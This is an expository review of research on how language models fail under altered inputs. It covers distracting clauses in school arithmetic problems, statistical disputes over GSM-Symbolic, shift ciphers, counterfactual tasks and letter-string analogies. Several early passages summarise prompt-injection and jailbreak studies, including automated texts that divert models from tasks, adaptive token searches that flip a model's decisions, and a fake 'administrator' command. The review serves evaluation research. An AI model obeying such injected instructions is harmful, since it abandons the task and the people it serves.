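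Some of these successful attacks may not have made the model err. Attack programs often use a second model to check that their changes have kept the meaning, and *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (Morris, 2020) points out that this second model can be the one that fails. In the paper's example, "Two bearded men sit side by side" implies "Two men are sitting down". A program changes the second sentence to "Two women are standing down", and the model under attack correctly answers that the sentences now contradict each other. The checking model rates the two versions of the second sentence as similar, so the program counts the correct answer as an error.

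Morris does not dismiss such attacks altogether, because he found genuine examples more than twice as often as failures of the checking model. He also cites a study in which people judged that two well-known attacks had kept the meaning about 65 per cent of the time. Rajeev and colleagues report a similar figure of 60 per cent, and Gupta and colleagues give a similar estimate for several other attack programs.

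### Longer reasoning and recent models

A model that reasons at length has more chances both to notice that a remark is irrelevant and to build on it. Longer reasoning does not seem harmful in itself. On school arithmetic problems, the attack in *Excessive Reasoning Attack on Reasoning LLMs* made one model's reasoning three times as long and another's eight times as long, without lowering their accuracy.

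Two studies from 2026 suggest that reasoning gives some protection. *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini on a task based on school arithmetic. Texts found by automated search succeeded much less often with the model's reasoning set to medium than at the default setting, though they still sometimes worked. However, the search was not run against the medium setting, and doing so might have produced more effective texts.

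*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) tested texts meant to divert a model from its assigned task. Texts found on a small Qwen model and designed to work across tasks succeeded 47.5 per cent of the time on that model, 29.6 per cent on a much larger Qwen model, and 22.3 per cent on a version of the larger model that reasons at length. They largely failed on models from other families. Transfer between language models may therefore depend more on shared training or design than on any patterns that all of them learn. CatAttack's phrases also transferred between closely related models, from V3 to R1.

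*Weakest Link in the Chain* (2025) tested models on inputs designed to defeat refusal training. Appended text succeeded more often against reasoning models than against other models (29.9 versus 7.7 per cent), although one of the three model families showed the opposite pattern.

A model's own working can also distract it. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) gave models several unrelated competition problems in one prompt and scored only the last. Every open-weight model they tested (one whose internal numbers anyone can download) became less accurate on that problem as they put more problems before it. Leading commercial models lost less accuracy. In a separate test, fixed rewrites of the problems, such as reversing words, also had little effect on GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Nobody had searched for rewrites that would make those two models fail, so the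 result gives little indication of their worst-case error.

A search that adapts to the model under test can still succeed. *FlipJev* (2026) describes attacks on Jev, a model that makes decisions about documents and attaches a probability to each decision. On emails where Jev had been confident, 11 of 28 searches found text that reversed its answer when added, after a median of 1,287 queries. The success rate was still rising when the searches reached their limit. In one case, seven tokens at the end of a long email turned a "yes" with a probability of 0.99 into a "no" with a probability of 0.77.

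## School arithmetic problems with new numbers and irrelevant clauses

CatAttack's remarks came from a search for text that makes models fail. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, instead chose their changes in advance and applied them to every question. They worked from GSM8K, a collection of more than 8,000 school maths problems that need only basic arithmetic. It had been public since 2021, and models scored highly on it, possibly because their training data contained some of the questions.

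The team, mostly at Apple, turned 100 of the test questions into templates with blanks for names and numbers. They added conditions to keep each version sensible, such as requiring a quantity to divide evenly so that the answer is a whole number. A program filled in each template in 50 ways, which gave 50 sets of 100 questions. All versions of a question need the same steps. Further templates add one or two clauses that make the problem longer. A last group, called GSM-NoOp, adds a clause that does not affect the answer.

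The team tested 25 models. Each prompt included eight solved problems before the question, and the models wrote out their working. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for six of the models, including o1-mini and o1-preview, two early reasoning models from OpenAI.

| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | One added clause | Two added clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
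| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 63.4 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 92.0 | 88.3 | 80.7 | 63.4 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.0 | 91.7 | 81.1 | 72.4 | 54.1 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 94.3 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesize that current models "are not capable of genuine logical reasoning" and instead try to reproduce steps from their training data. They conclude more cautiously that the models' reasoning "may be more akin to sophisticated pattern matching". This is a missing-competence reading, based on several results that vary widely in strength.

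### New names and new numbers

When Mirzadeh and colleagues changed only the names of people, places, foods and currencies, average scores stayed close to those on the original questions. Changing only the numbers lowered the averages more, and changing both lowered them further. With both changed, 22 of the 25 models scored lower than on the originals. The researchers suggest data contamination as one explanation.

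They also stress how much scores varied between sets. Gemma 2 9B scored more than 12 points higher on its best set than on its worst, and Phi-3.5-mini about 15 points higher. In their view, a schoolchild who really understood the mathematics would not score so differently when only the names had changed.

Both findings depend on how much variation chance would produce. If a model answers a proportion *p* of a certain kind of question correctly, its score on *n* such questions has a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of

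$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.9\times 0.1}{100}}=0.03$$

A model with 90 per cent accuracy would usually score between 84 and 96 on a set of 100 questions, because the standard error is 3 points. GPT-4o-mini and o1-preview both fell by 3.3 points. Their accuracy was higher, so their standard error is about 2 points, and a fall of that size is within normal variation.

The variation between sets is also roughly what chance would produce. Gemma 2 9B averaged 79 per cent. If it had a 79 per cent chance of answering each question correctly, its scores would have a standard deviation of about 4 points. The actual standard deviation was 3 points, lower because some questions are nearly always easy for the model and others nearly always hard. With that spread, the best of 50 sets would typically be about 13 points above the worst.

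### The reply to the statistical objection

Desi Ivanova, Ilija Ilievski and Momchil Konstantinov published a statistical critique in 2025, and Mirzadeh's team responded in a revised appendix. The team had used a one-sample t-test, which treats the score on the original 100 questions as exact. The average over 50 sets has a standard error of only about 0.4 points, so even a one-point drop can be statistically significant under this test, meaning that chance would rarely produce it. According to the team, Ivanova's group argued that both scores are samples and that a two-sample z-test, which allows for chance error in each, would be more suitable. Mirzadeh's team accepts that its results are not significant under those assumptions.

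They reject the assumptions, however. They argue that an ideal reasoner always solves the problems it understands and always fails the others, rather than having a 90 per cent chance of solving each one. It is like a pupil who has mastered primary-school arithmetic but has never seen algebra. If such a reasoner gets the original question right, it should get every renamed version right too. But Gemma 2 9B sometimes failed renamed versions of questions it had answered correctly.

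This reply shows that the model is inconsistent, but the disputed claim is that its average accuracy is lower on new versions. Inconsistency also does not establish that the model lacks the method, since a person who knows how to add still makes mistakes. Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that people's performance varies too, and they believe it varies extremely little on problems this simple, but they report no measurements of this.

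### A reanalysis of 20 models

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the original questions and the new versions on 20 of the open-weight models. They analysed the answers with mixed-effects regression, which gives each of the 100 questions its own difficulty level and estimates how much the odds of a right answer change when the model gets a new version. To measure the uncertainty, they repeated the estimate on 2,000 random resamples of the questions.

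Eight of the 20 models showed a significant change when tested one at a time. Twenty tests will produce about one false alarm on average even if nothing has changed, so Długosz and colleagues also corrected for the number of tests. Only the fall in Microsoft's phi-2, from 60.0 to 39.7 per cent, remained significant.

The other 19 models may still have been affected. A test with 100 questions can easily miss a change of a few points, and 19 of the 20 models did worse on the new versions. The average drop across all 20 was about 5 points. But the models all answered the same questions, so a single flaw in the new versions could have lowered all their scores.

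Długosz and colleagues found a possible flaw in that the new versions tend to contain larger numbers, although Mirzadeh's team had reported that the range of numbers did not increase significantly. Długosz and colleagues added up the logarithms of the whole numbers in each question, which roughly counts their digits. After they adjusted for this total, the change in performance remained significant for four of the eight models, before any correction for multiple tests.

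Mirzadeh's own data suggest that larger numbers could lower scores by causing more arithmetic errors. The calculations that Gemma 2 9B wrote out were correct 98.9 per cent of the time on the original problems and 98.3 per cent on the new versions. At these rates, the chance of at least one error in a problem with four calculations would rise from about 4.3 to 6.6 per cent. This is a small increase, but many of the drops in dispute are only a few points.

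The rerun also casts doubt on some of the original figures. For several models, Mirzadeh and colleagues list identical scores on the new versions of the problems for the ordinary and instruction-trained forms, probably because of a copying error. One is Gemma 7B, which had the largest reported fall of any model, from 50.0 to 25.6 per cent. In the rerun, its score went from 48.0 to 47.7 per cent. The two studies may have used different versions of the models, which could explain other discrepancies between their results.

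Długosz and colleagues then varied the format of the solved examples and answers for the eight models with a significant change. One format reworded the solution steps, and another listed the known facts and the goal before the solution. In a third, the model wrote a short Python program and a computer did the arithmetic. The table shows the change from the original to the new versions, in percentage points, for four of these models.

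| Model | Original format | Reworded working | Facts listed first | Python program | Suggested weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-2 | −20.3 | −8.0 | −17.0 | +3.6 | Arithmetic with larger numbers |
| Gemma 2B | −7.0 | −10.1 | +2.5 | −0.6 | Keeping track of which number belongs to what |
| Gemma 2 9B | −7.9 | −5.5 | −0.8 | −2.2 | Reliance on learned patterns |
| Llama 3 8B | −7.6 | −4.4 | −2.8 | +7.1 | Following a format while solving the problem |

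The evidence for a performance limit is strongest for phi-2, whose drop in accuracy disappeared when the computer did the arithmetic. The programs it wrote were right on 66.6 per cent of the new versions, compared with 39.7 per cent for its ordinary answers. Llama 3 8B had a different problem. Its accuracy on the *original* questions fell from 55 per cent to 21 with the reworded working and to 16 with the facts listed first, and many of its answers were empty.

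The other two explanations are more speculative. Gemma 2B solved only 12 per cent of the original questions when it listed the facts first, which leaves little room for a further drop. Gemma 2 9B's 5.5-point change was not significant and its 7.9-point change was, but the two are too close to show that the format made a difference. Długosz and colleagues present all four explanations as hypotheses that researchers would need to test by examining the networks' internal workings.

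### Added steps

The reanalysis did not cover the problems with added clauses, where accuracy drops much more. In one example, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour costs $31. One added clause lowers the price to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, which brings the total to $24. A second clause gives a 25 per cent discount on bills over $10, which reduces the total further to $18.

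These longer problems would be harder for people too, so they are not adversarial examples in the usual sense. A model that is right 95 per cent of the time on each step will make more errors on six steps than on three. Mirzadeh and colleagues base their argument on the rate at which accuracy fell, which increased as the problems grew longer even though the number of steps rose only steadily.

Phi-3-mini shows this pattern. It scored 85.9 per cent on a version with one clause removed, then 80.7, 63.4 and 37.5 as clauses were added. If each clause added one step with the same chance of success, each score would be the same fraction of the one before, but the fractions are 0.94, 0.79 and 0.59. However, the later clauses may be harder than the earlier ones. To apply the discount in the phone example, the model must work out the bill, compare it with a threshold and then take a percentage. Mirzadeh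 and colleagues note that one clause does not always add exactly one step.

On problems with two added clauses, most of Gemma 2 9B's errors must have come from choosing the wrong calculations or leaving some out, because arithmetic mistakes cannot explain so large a decline. The model's individual calculations were still correct 97.1 per cent of the time. At that rate, it would get about 16 per cent of six-calculation problems wrong, but it got 58 per cent of these problems wrong.

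The team fine-tuned Phi-3.5-mini on 10,000 problems with one added clause, built from templates not used in the test. The model improved slightly on other problems with one added clause but got worse on those with two. This is what we would expect if the model lacked the underlying competence, although the result comes from one small model and one training run.

OpenAI's o1-preview did not decline, scoring 93.6 per cent on the shortened problems and 94.0 per cent on those with two added clauses. The weaker models' decline was therefore not caused by a limit on language models in general. The comparison cannot separate the effects of o1-preview's longer working and better training, because it differed from the other models in both.

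### Irrelevant clauses and the kiwi problem

In the best-known GSM-NoOp problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks double Friday's number, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". How many kiwis does he have? Their size doesn't affect the count, so the answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

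The models made similar mistakes on other problems. In one, Liam buys school supplies at stated prices, and the question is what he should pay now, "assuming that due to inflation, prices were 10% cheaper last year". The total is $291, but o1-preview took off 10 per cent and answered $261.90, which is what he would have paid last year. Mirzadeh and colleagues found that models often turned remarks into operations, for instance by multiplying at any mention of a discount.

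The largest drop, which the abstract gives as "up to 65%", is in percentage points. Phi-3-mini fell from 85.0 per cent on the original 100 questions to 18.0, so it lost nearly four-fifths of its right answers. GPT-4o scored 31.8 points lower on questions with the irrelevant clause than on the new versions without it, and o1-preview scored 15.3 points lower. These differences are far larger than the chance errors at issue in the statistical dispute, and Długosz and colleagues did not re-examine them.

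A possible objection is that the models interpreted the problems as a cooperative reader would. People usually assume that a speaker mentions something because it matters, and school problems strengthen that expectation because nearly every number in them is needed. A pupil might reasonably suppose that the five small kiwis mattered. Mirzadeh and colleagues make the related suggestion that the models' training problems contained only necessary information.

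The objection is stronger for some problems than for others. In one problem, someone buys ten loaves at $9 each and ten muffins at $3 each, and the question is how much more the loaves cost "if we plan to donate" three loaves and two muffins. The intended answer is $60, but both o1 models removed the donated items and answered $39. Because the condition is part of the question itself, a reader has some reason to think it should affect the answer. The objection is much weaker for the inflation problem, where the question is what Liam should pay *now*.

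The team's experiments with solved examples partly test whether models make these errors because they expect the extra clause to be relevant. In one, the eight examples before the question were GSM-NoOp problems whose solutions ignored the extra clause. A cooperative reader should learn from these that the clauses don't matter. Llama 3 8B did no better than before, and Phi-3 did slightly worse. Expecting the clause to be relevant therefore doesn't seem to explain those models' errors, unless they were also unable to learn from the examples.

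In another experiment, the eight examples in the prompt were solved versions of the same question without the extra clause. A model could have succeeded by copying the steps and substituting the new numbers. Several models still failed, while some that were weaker on ordinary problems improved considerably. The failures are hard to explain as simple pattern matching, because the nearest pattern was in the prompt and would have given the right answer. The models that failed responded to the new clause instead, perhaps because of a more general tendency to use every number in a problem.

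Human scores on the same questions would help show how misleading the clauses are, but Mirzadeh and colleagues report none. Jia and Liang's distracting sentences, added at random, lowered people's scores by only about 3 points, but they did not attach a new number to something the question asked about. Another check would be to pair the original problem with a version in which the five kiwis are rotten and Oliver throws them away, making 185 correct. A model that follows the meaning should answer 185 to that version and 190 to the original, whereas one that subtracts by habit would answer 185 to both.

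### Newer models and new numbers

In *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks*, Barker, Lakha and colleagues (2026) automated the process of changing the numbers in problems. In one GSM8K problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, for a total of 72. A language model writes the calculation as a formula and proposes new values, such as 30 friends and a fifth as many. A program works out the new answer (36), and automatic checks reject versions whose wording no longer fits the formula.

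The team started with 1,885 GSM8K problems that OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS had answered correctly, and 732 of the new versions passed every check. They then tested three models:

| Model | Original GSM8K problems | Versions with new numbers | Reported drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 81.4% | 74.2% | 25.8 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70B) | 83.0% | 80.6% | 19.4 points |
| GPT-OSS (120B) | 94.3% | 87.8% | 12.2 points |

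The reported drops overstate the effect. Barker and colleagues measure them from 100 per cent because GPT-OSS had solved all 1,885 source problems. Gemma 4 and DeepSeek-R1 could have solved at most about 86 and 88 per cent of these, and GPT-OSS might fail some of them on a second attempt. Comparing directly with each model's score on the original problems gives drops of 7.2, 2.4 and 6.4 points, but this is also inexact because the 732 problems are a selected group.

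Some of the errors may have nothing to do with arithmetic. Barker and colleagues warn that an answer may be marked wrong because it was long and got cut off, or because their program failed to find the final number in it. GPT-4o scored 95.2 per cent on GSM8K in 2024, so scores of 81 and 83 per cent from newer models suggest that such errors were common. Automatic checks can also miss a badly worded problem.

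The three models answered between 96.6 and 100 per cent of problems correctly when the numbers were changed in two collections of shorter, more regular problems. They are therefore unlikely to depend on memorised numbers in general. The remaining weakness on GSM8K seems to involve its longer and more varied wording, either because that wording is harder for the models or because the automatic rewriting introduces more mistakes.

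### Newer models, distraction and impossible premises

In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) made 4,473 altered versions of the 100 questions behind GSM-Symbolic and tested four models from 2024 and 2025 on them. Some versions contain irrelevant sentences, and others have paraphrases, spelling errors or unusual layouts. The accuracy score for each kind of change gives more weight to questions whose text changed more.

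OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini scored 96.6 per cent on questions with irrelevant sentences added, compared with 98.0 on the unaltered questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Microsoft's small Phi-4-mini also did about as well as they did without the added sentences. GPT-4o-mini, the only one of the four that Mirzadeh's team had also tested, fell from 89.3 to 68.3 per cent. The other three models' results are much better than those from 2024, but the tests are not equivalent. Golsefid's added sentences give background on the same topic, and they had to pass an automatic check for irrelevance. A clause like the one about small kiwis, which gives a number for something the question asks about, is probably harder to ignore.

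Neither study tested the leading models of 2026. The closest evidence comes from Golikov and colleagues, who found that fixed rewrites of much harder competition problems had little effect on GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It would be surprising if such models still lost 15 points on the original GSM-NoOp questions, which have also been public since 2024 and may now be in their training data.

Other changes still caused errors in all four models Golsefid tested. One was an added instruction that conflicted with the problem, such as a false command from an "administrator". o4-mini scored 87.1 per cent on these questions and Phi-4-mini scored 56.1 per cent. A model that obeys such a command gets the answer wrong because it followed the wrong instruction, which tells us little about its grasp of arithmetic.

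Golsefid also made some questions impossible to answer, so that the right response was to point out the problem. When essential information was missing, the four models did this in 92 to 95 per cent of cases. When the question rested on an impossible premise, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini did so in only 7 or 8 per cent of cases, and usually calculated an answer instead. Phi-4-mini, the weakest of the four at ordinary arithmetic, pointed out the problem in 47 per cent of cases.

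The models ignored a fact that should have stopped the calculation, which is nearly the opposite of the mistake in the kiwi problem. Better arithmetic evidently didn't help, since o4-mini did no better than GPT-4o-mini. The prompt may have contributed by telling the models to return a final number, but they still objected under the same instruction when information was missing. The models may have treated the premise as part of a story, as a pupil might when calculating the cost of feeding a dragon. The scores also depend on GPT-4o-mini's judgement of whether each response recognised the problem, which Golsefid did not check against human judgements.

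## Ciphers, number bases and alphabets in rare versions

The altered word problems in GSM-Symbolic kept the ordinary rules of arithmetic. Other researchers have changed a rule, for instance by asking for a sum in base nine or for the next letter in a shuffled alphabet. The method for solving the problem stays much the same, but the new version is far rarer in training text. A model with a general method should do about equally well on both.

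### Predicting errors from next-word prediction

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, tried to predict failures before looking for them. (R. Thomas McCoy had also led the work on HANS.) A biologist would expect a bird that hides seeds and digs them up months later to have a good memory for places. In the same way, McCoy's team argue, a language model should show the marks of the job it was trained for, which is to predict the next word of internet text. "Autoregression" is the technical name for that job. The team expected accuracy to depend on three probabilities, even in tasks with a single right answer:

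- Task probability is how likely a task is to turn up in a random sample of text. A model has had more practice at common tasks.
- Output probability is how likely the right answer is as a piece of text.
- Input probability is how likely the text in the question is. The team expected this to matter less than the output.

The argument about outputs rests on Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{output}\mid\text{input})\;\propto\;P(\text{input}\mid\text{output})\times P(\text{output})$$

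The first term on the right measures how well a candidate answer fits the question, and the second measures how common the answer is as text. Only one answer fits a coded message, so the first term should be zero for all the others and the second should make no difference. But a model that has learned the code imperfectly also gives some weight to wrong candidates, so it will tend to favour the candidate that is most common as text. McCoy and colleagues claim only that the network should behave as if it performed this calculation.

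### Shift ciphers

The main example is the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "How are you?" becomes "Ipx bsf zpv?" The same procedure decodes all 25 possible shifts.

People use some shifts much more than others. Members of online forums write hints and spoilers with a shift of 13 so that nobody reads them by accident. This shift is also convenient because the alphabet has 26 letters, so applying it twice restores the message. Julius Caesar made a shift of 3 famous, and writers explaining the idea often use a shift of 1.

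The team gave GPT-4 100 ordinary news sentences in each of the 25 ciphers, stating the shift and including one example. It decoded 82 per cent of them with a shift of 1, 76 per cent with a shift of 3 and about half with a shift of 13. On every other shift it scored below 3 per cent, including 2 per cent on a shift of 2. Difficulty can't explain this pattern, since counting back two places is no harder than counting back three. Frequency doesn't fully explain it either, since a shift of 13 was by far the most common in the web text the team examined, yet GPT-4 did better with 1 and 3. The team suggests that GPT-4's training data had a different mix of documents from that web text.

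To vary the probability of the output, the researchers replaced words in the news sentences with unlikely ones and then shuffled the result. "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" and then "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" When the cipher shifted each letter by 13 places, GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of the original sentences and 13 per cent of the shuffled ones.

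GPT-4's mistakes also tended towards likely text, as predicted. When the team changed the last word of the bridge sentence to "owl", GPT-4 decoded that word as "own". Across all such sentences, it produced the likelier word more often than the right one. With a shift of 10, its answers had little connection with the message, and it decoded a sentence about a university professor as the start of Hamlet's "To be or not to be". Input probability had a smaller effect. When GPT-4 *encoded* sentences with a shift of 13, it scored 21 per cent on likely sentences and 11 per cent on unlikely ones.

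*Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) tested models on shift ciphers and measured accuracy on the first, second and third characters of each answer. Accuracy usually fell from one character to the next. The exception was GPT-4o on English words with a shift of 3, as in Caesar's cipher, where accuracy held steady. Its accuracy did not hold steady on nonsense words with the same shift. GPT-4o had probably memorised how English words look in Caesar's cipher, because a procedure that moves each letter three places would work equally well on nonsense.

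### Frequency as a cause

The cipher results are the most extreme, but GPT-4 also did worse on rare versions of other tasks:

| Common version | GPT-4 | Rare version | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join the first letters of a list of words | 76% | Join the second letters | 3% |
| Sort words alphabetically | 80% | Sort them in reverse | 32% |
| Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 (Celsius to Fahrenheit) | 33% | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 0% |
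| Translate into Pig Latin, which adds "-ay" to words | 39% | Use an invented form that adds "-uv" | 13% |

These comparisons leave open whether the rare versions are harder for some other reason, but sorting offers a control. Alphabetical order appears in web text about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, while ascending and descending order appear about equally often. GPT-4 sorted numbers almost equally well in both directions (82 and 80 per cent), so working backwards is not difficult for it in general.

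Counting gives similar evidence. GPT-4 made more mistakes on longer lists, as expected. But when it counted words, its accuracy correlated more strongly with how often the correct number appears in web text (rank correlation 0.84) than with the length of the list (0.70). It could count 30 letters correctly and then answer "30" for a list of 29.

All of this evidence is correlational. The team could not see GPT-4's training data, so they estimated frequencies from public collections of web text. They also did not train a model on more examples of a rare task to see whether it improved. Still, frequency accounts for the results on several unrelated tasks, and no other single explanation obviously does.

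McCoy and colleagues say that rare versions are harder for models but not impossible. Most of their prompts asked only for the answer, and they acknowledge that letting a model work step by step can raise its score considerably. A score of 2 per cent on a cipher is therefore compatible with all three readings until someone repeats the test and lets the model show more working.

### The same tests on a reasoning model

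*When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested OpenAI's o1-preview and found that the difference in performance between common and rare versions of a task nearly disappeared. On acronyms, for example, the model scored 100 per cent using words' first letters and 99.9 per cent using their second letters.

Near-perfect scores can hide a difference, so the team made two of the tasks harder. When o1-preview sorted lists in which every word began with "i", it again did better in alphabetical order than in reverse. On shift ciphers, it did about equally well with shifts of 13 and 12 when the hidden sentence was likely, but better with 13 when the sentence was less likely.

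The rare versions also sometimes required more effort even when accuracy was the same. o1-preview wrote far more working for second-letter acronyms than for first-letter ones, but there was almost no such difference for sorting and two other tasks.

Output probability still clearly affected performance. On ciphers, o1-preview's accuracy ranged from 92 per cent for the most likely sentences to 47 per cent for the least likely. McCoy's team suggest two causes. A model that writes out its working is still predicting text, so the working may favour likely words. The model may also be more likely to produce working that ends in a plausible answer.

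o1-preview's near-perfect scores on second-letter acronyms are evidence against the idea that language models cannot learn a general method for such tasks, but they do not show why GPT-4 did worse. GPT-4 may have had the method but lacked room to work through it. Alternatively, working step by step may have let o1-preview replace an unfamiliar task with familiar ones, such as spelling each word and picking out a letter. Better training may also explain part of the improvement, as with GSM-Symbolic.

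o1-preview is itself two years old. The closest newer evidence is that GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro coped well with Golikov and colleagues' rewritten problems. Those models had to *read* unlikely text, however, and McCoy's team found that having to write it causes more trouble.

### Counterfactual versions of familiar tasks

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, tested the same idea more systematically. They took 11 tasks and wrote a counterfactual version of each, in which the prompt replaces a usual assumption with a different one. In one task, for example, the model adds two numbers in base ten in the default version and in another base in the counterfactual version.

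Base nine has no digit 9. The places in a number stand for ones, nines and eighty-ones, so 47 means four nines and seven ones, or forty-three. To add 47 and 35 in base nine:

1. Add the ones: 7 + 5 is twelve, which is one nine and three left over. Write 3 and carry 1.
2. Add the nines: 4 + 3 + 1 is eight. Write 8.

In base nine, 47 + 35 = 83. Converting to base ten confirms this, since 43 + 32 = 75, which is eight nines and three. A model that ignored the instruction to use base nine would answer 82. Wu's team used only sums whose answers differ between the two bases, so a model that always added in base ten would score zero.

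A model might fail such a test because it had not understood the new rule. Wu and colleagues therefore added a comprehension check, a much easier question that also depends on the rule. For base nine, they asked which number follows a given number. Half of the questions used numbers ending in 8, where the model has to carry (18 is followed by 20). GPT-4 got 90 per cent of these questions right. The table gives GPT-4's scores on several tasks when it was told to think step by step.

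| Task | Changed assumption | Default version | Changed version | Comprehension check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add two-digit numbers | Base nine | 98.2% | 38.6% | 90.0% |
| Work out what a Python program returns | Positions in a list start at 1, not 0 | 73.5% | 24.8% | 90.9% |
| Judge whether a conclusion follows | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% | 97.4% |
| Give coordinates for three objects | North and south swapped | 98.0% | 71.0% | 100% |
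| Complete a set of cards in the game SET | One matching rule inverted | 100% | 61.0% | 96.0% |
| Judge whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swap places | 87.8% | 53.6% | 100% |

Misunderstanding the rule might explain a loss of about 10 points in base nine, but not one of 60. In chess, GPT-4 always located the knights and bishops correctly, yet it scored barely above the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

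Some of the changed versions may be harder in themselves, but how common a base is again predicts the results better than how difficult it is. Wu and colleagues point out that sums in base 9 are slightly longer on average than sums in base 10. Sums in base 8 are longer still, yet GPT-4 scored 60.2 per cent on them, and 82.3 per cent when it answered without writing out its working. Programmers often use bases 8 and 16, and all four models tested did better in those bases than in 9 and 11.

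GPT-4's score in base nine also rose from 38.6 to 88.4 per cent after it was given 16 solved sums, without retraining. That would be hard to explain if it completely lacked the ability. Wu's team put more weight on the remaining gap, because GPT-4 scored 99.9 per cent in base ten under the same conditions and further examples were adding little. The examples were in the same base as the test, so we cannot tell whether GPT-4 had learned a method for all bases. Giving it examples in base eight and then testing it in base nine would have been a better check.

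### What a partial drop shows

The score of 38.6 per cent in base nine lies between the zero expected of a model that only recited base-ten sums and the close to 98 per cent expected of one that applied a single procedure in every base. Wu and colleagues conclude that models combine reasoning and recitation to varying degrees. They add that the models and problem types with the best default scores usually had the best counterfactual scores too, which suggests that the two versions require some of the same ability.

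That conclusion is reasonable, but a score well above chance is weaker evidence of a general procedure than it looks. A model could add two-digit base-nine numbers as if they were in base ten and then correct the result. Each carry in base nine makes the correct written answer higher than the base-ten one, by 1 if it comes from the ones column and by 10 if it comes from the nines column. If Wu's team drew their numbers evenly, a model that *always* added 10 would get about 41 per cent of the sums right. There is no particular reason to think that GPT-4 did this, but a crude patch like this can reach GPT-4's score, so that score should be compared with the best available shortcut rather than with random guessing.

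Longer sums are a partial check, because a patch of that kind covers fewer of the possible combinations of carries. With four-digit numbers, GPT-4's score in base nine fell to 14.6 per cent, against 83.4 per cent in base ten. Ordinary slips would also accumulate over more columns, so the fall does not show that GPT-4 used a patch. Wu and colleagues take the slower decline in base ten as a sign of memorisation, but GPT-4 is unlikely to have stored the answers to four-digit sums, as there are tens of millions of such sums. It more probably had a well-practised procedure for base ten that it could only partly adapt to other bases, which is close to the distribution-shift reading.

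People might also do worse in base nine. Wu and colleagues hypothesize, without data, that people may lose accuracy when time is short but have the competence to adapt if they can work slowly and check their answers. The 2026 test with altered laws of physics suggests that newer models, like older ones, adapt only partly.

### Letter-string analogies

Researchers collected human results in a dispute over analogies between strings of letters. If *abcd* changes to *abce*, what should *ijkl* change to? Most people answer *ijkm*, replacing the last letter with its successor. Harder problems combine such a change with others, such as doubling every letter or reversing the order.

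In 2023 the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu gave problems like these to GPT-3 and to 57 students. GPT-3 beat the students' average on most types of problem, and the researchers concluded that it had an emergent ability to reason by analogy, meaning one that nobody had trained it for directly. Critics suspected that GPT-3 was relying on the familiar alphabet.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Lewis and Mitchell, 2024) tested this on GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and 263 people recruited online, using problems with altered alphabets. Some alphabets had between 2 and 20 letters moved, and others used symbols in place of letters. The prompt printed the new alphabet in full. If *b* and *u* change places, for instance, the alphabet starts *a u c d e*, and *u* is the successor of *a*.

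On the simplest analogy problems, people stayed accurate with the altered alphabets, while the models' accuracy fell sharply. The gap was smaller on more complex problems, because both people and models did poorly on them even with the normal alphabet. People had a little help, since each of them first tried an example and saw its solution.

### Webb's reply

Webb's team had already answered an earlier version of this criticism and a similar one from Damian Hodel and Jevin West. *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2024) argues that a shuffled alphabet tests two skills at once. The model must see the analogy, and it must also count to find each letter's position in an unfamiliar list. Language models were known to count badly. On this account, GPT-4 could reason by analogy, but its poor counting led to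 wrong answers.

To test the explanation, they let GPT-4 write and run short programs. Without being told to, it used them to look up positions in the alphabet. Some problems involved the next letter in the shuffled alphabet and others the next but one. About 100 people solved each kind. Without code, GPT-4 did significantly worse than people, but with code it did about as well. Many of its errors (46 per cent) followed a simpler rule that was still valid, compared with 39 per cent of people's errors in Lewis and Mitchell's earlier study. People also found the next-but-one problems harder, so their accuracy depends on the version of the task too.

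The performance-limit reading needs this kind of evidence, but the experiment changed more than the access to code. Webb and colleagues told the ordinary GPT-4 to give only the answer, while the version with code usually reasoned at length before it answered. Some or all of the improvement could have come from that reasoning. A third condition, with written reasoning but no code, would have separated the effects of reasoning and code. The version with code also solved only 120 problems, and when it declined to answer, the researchers ran it again until it did.

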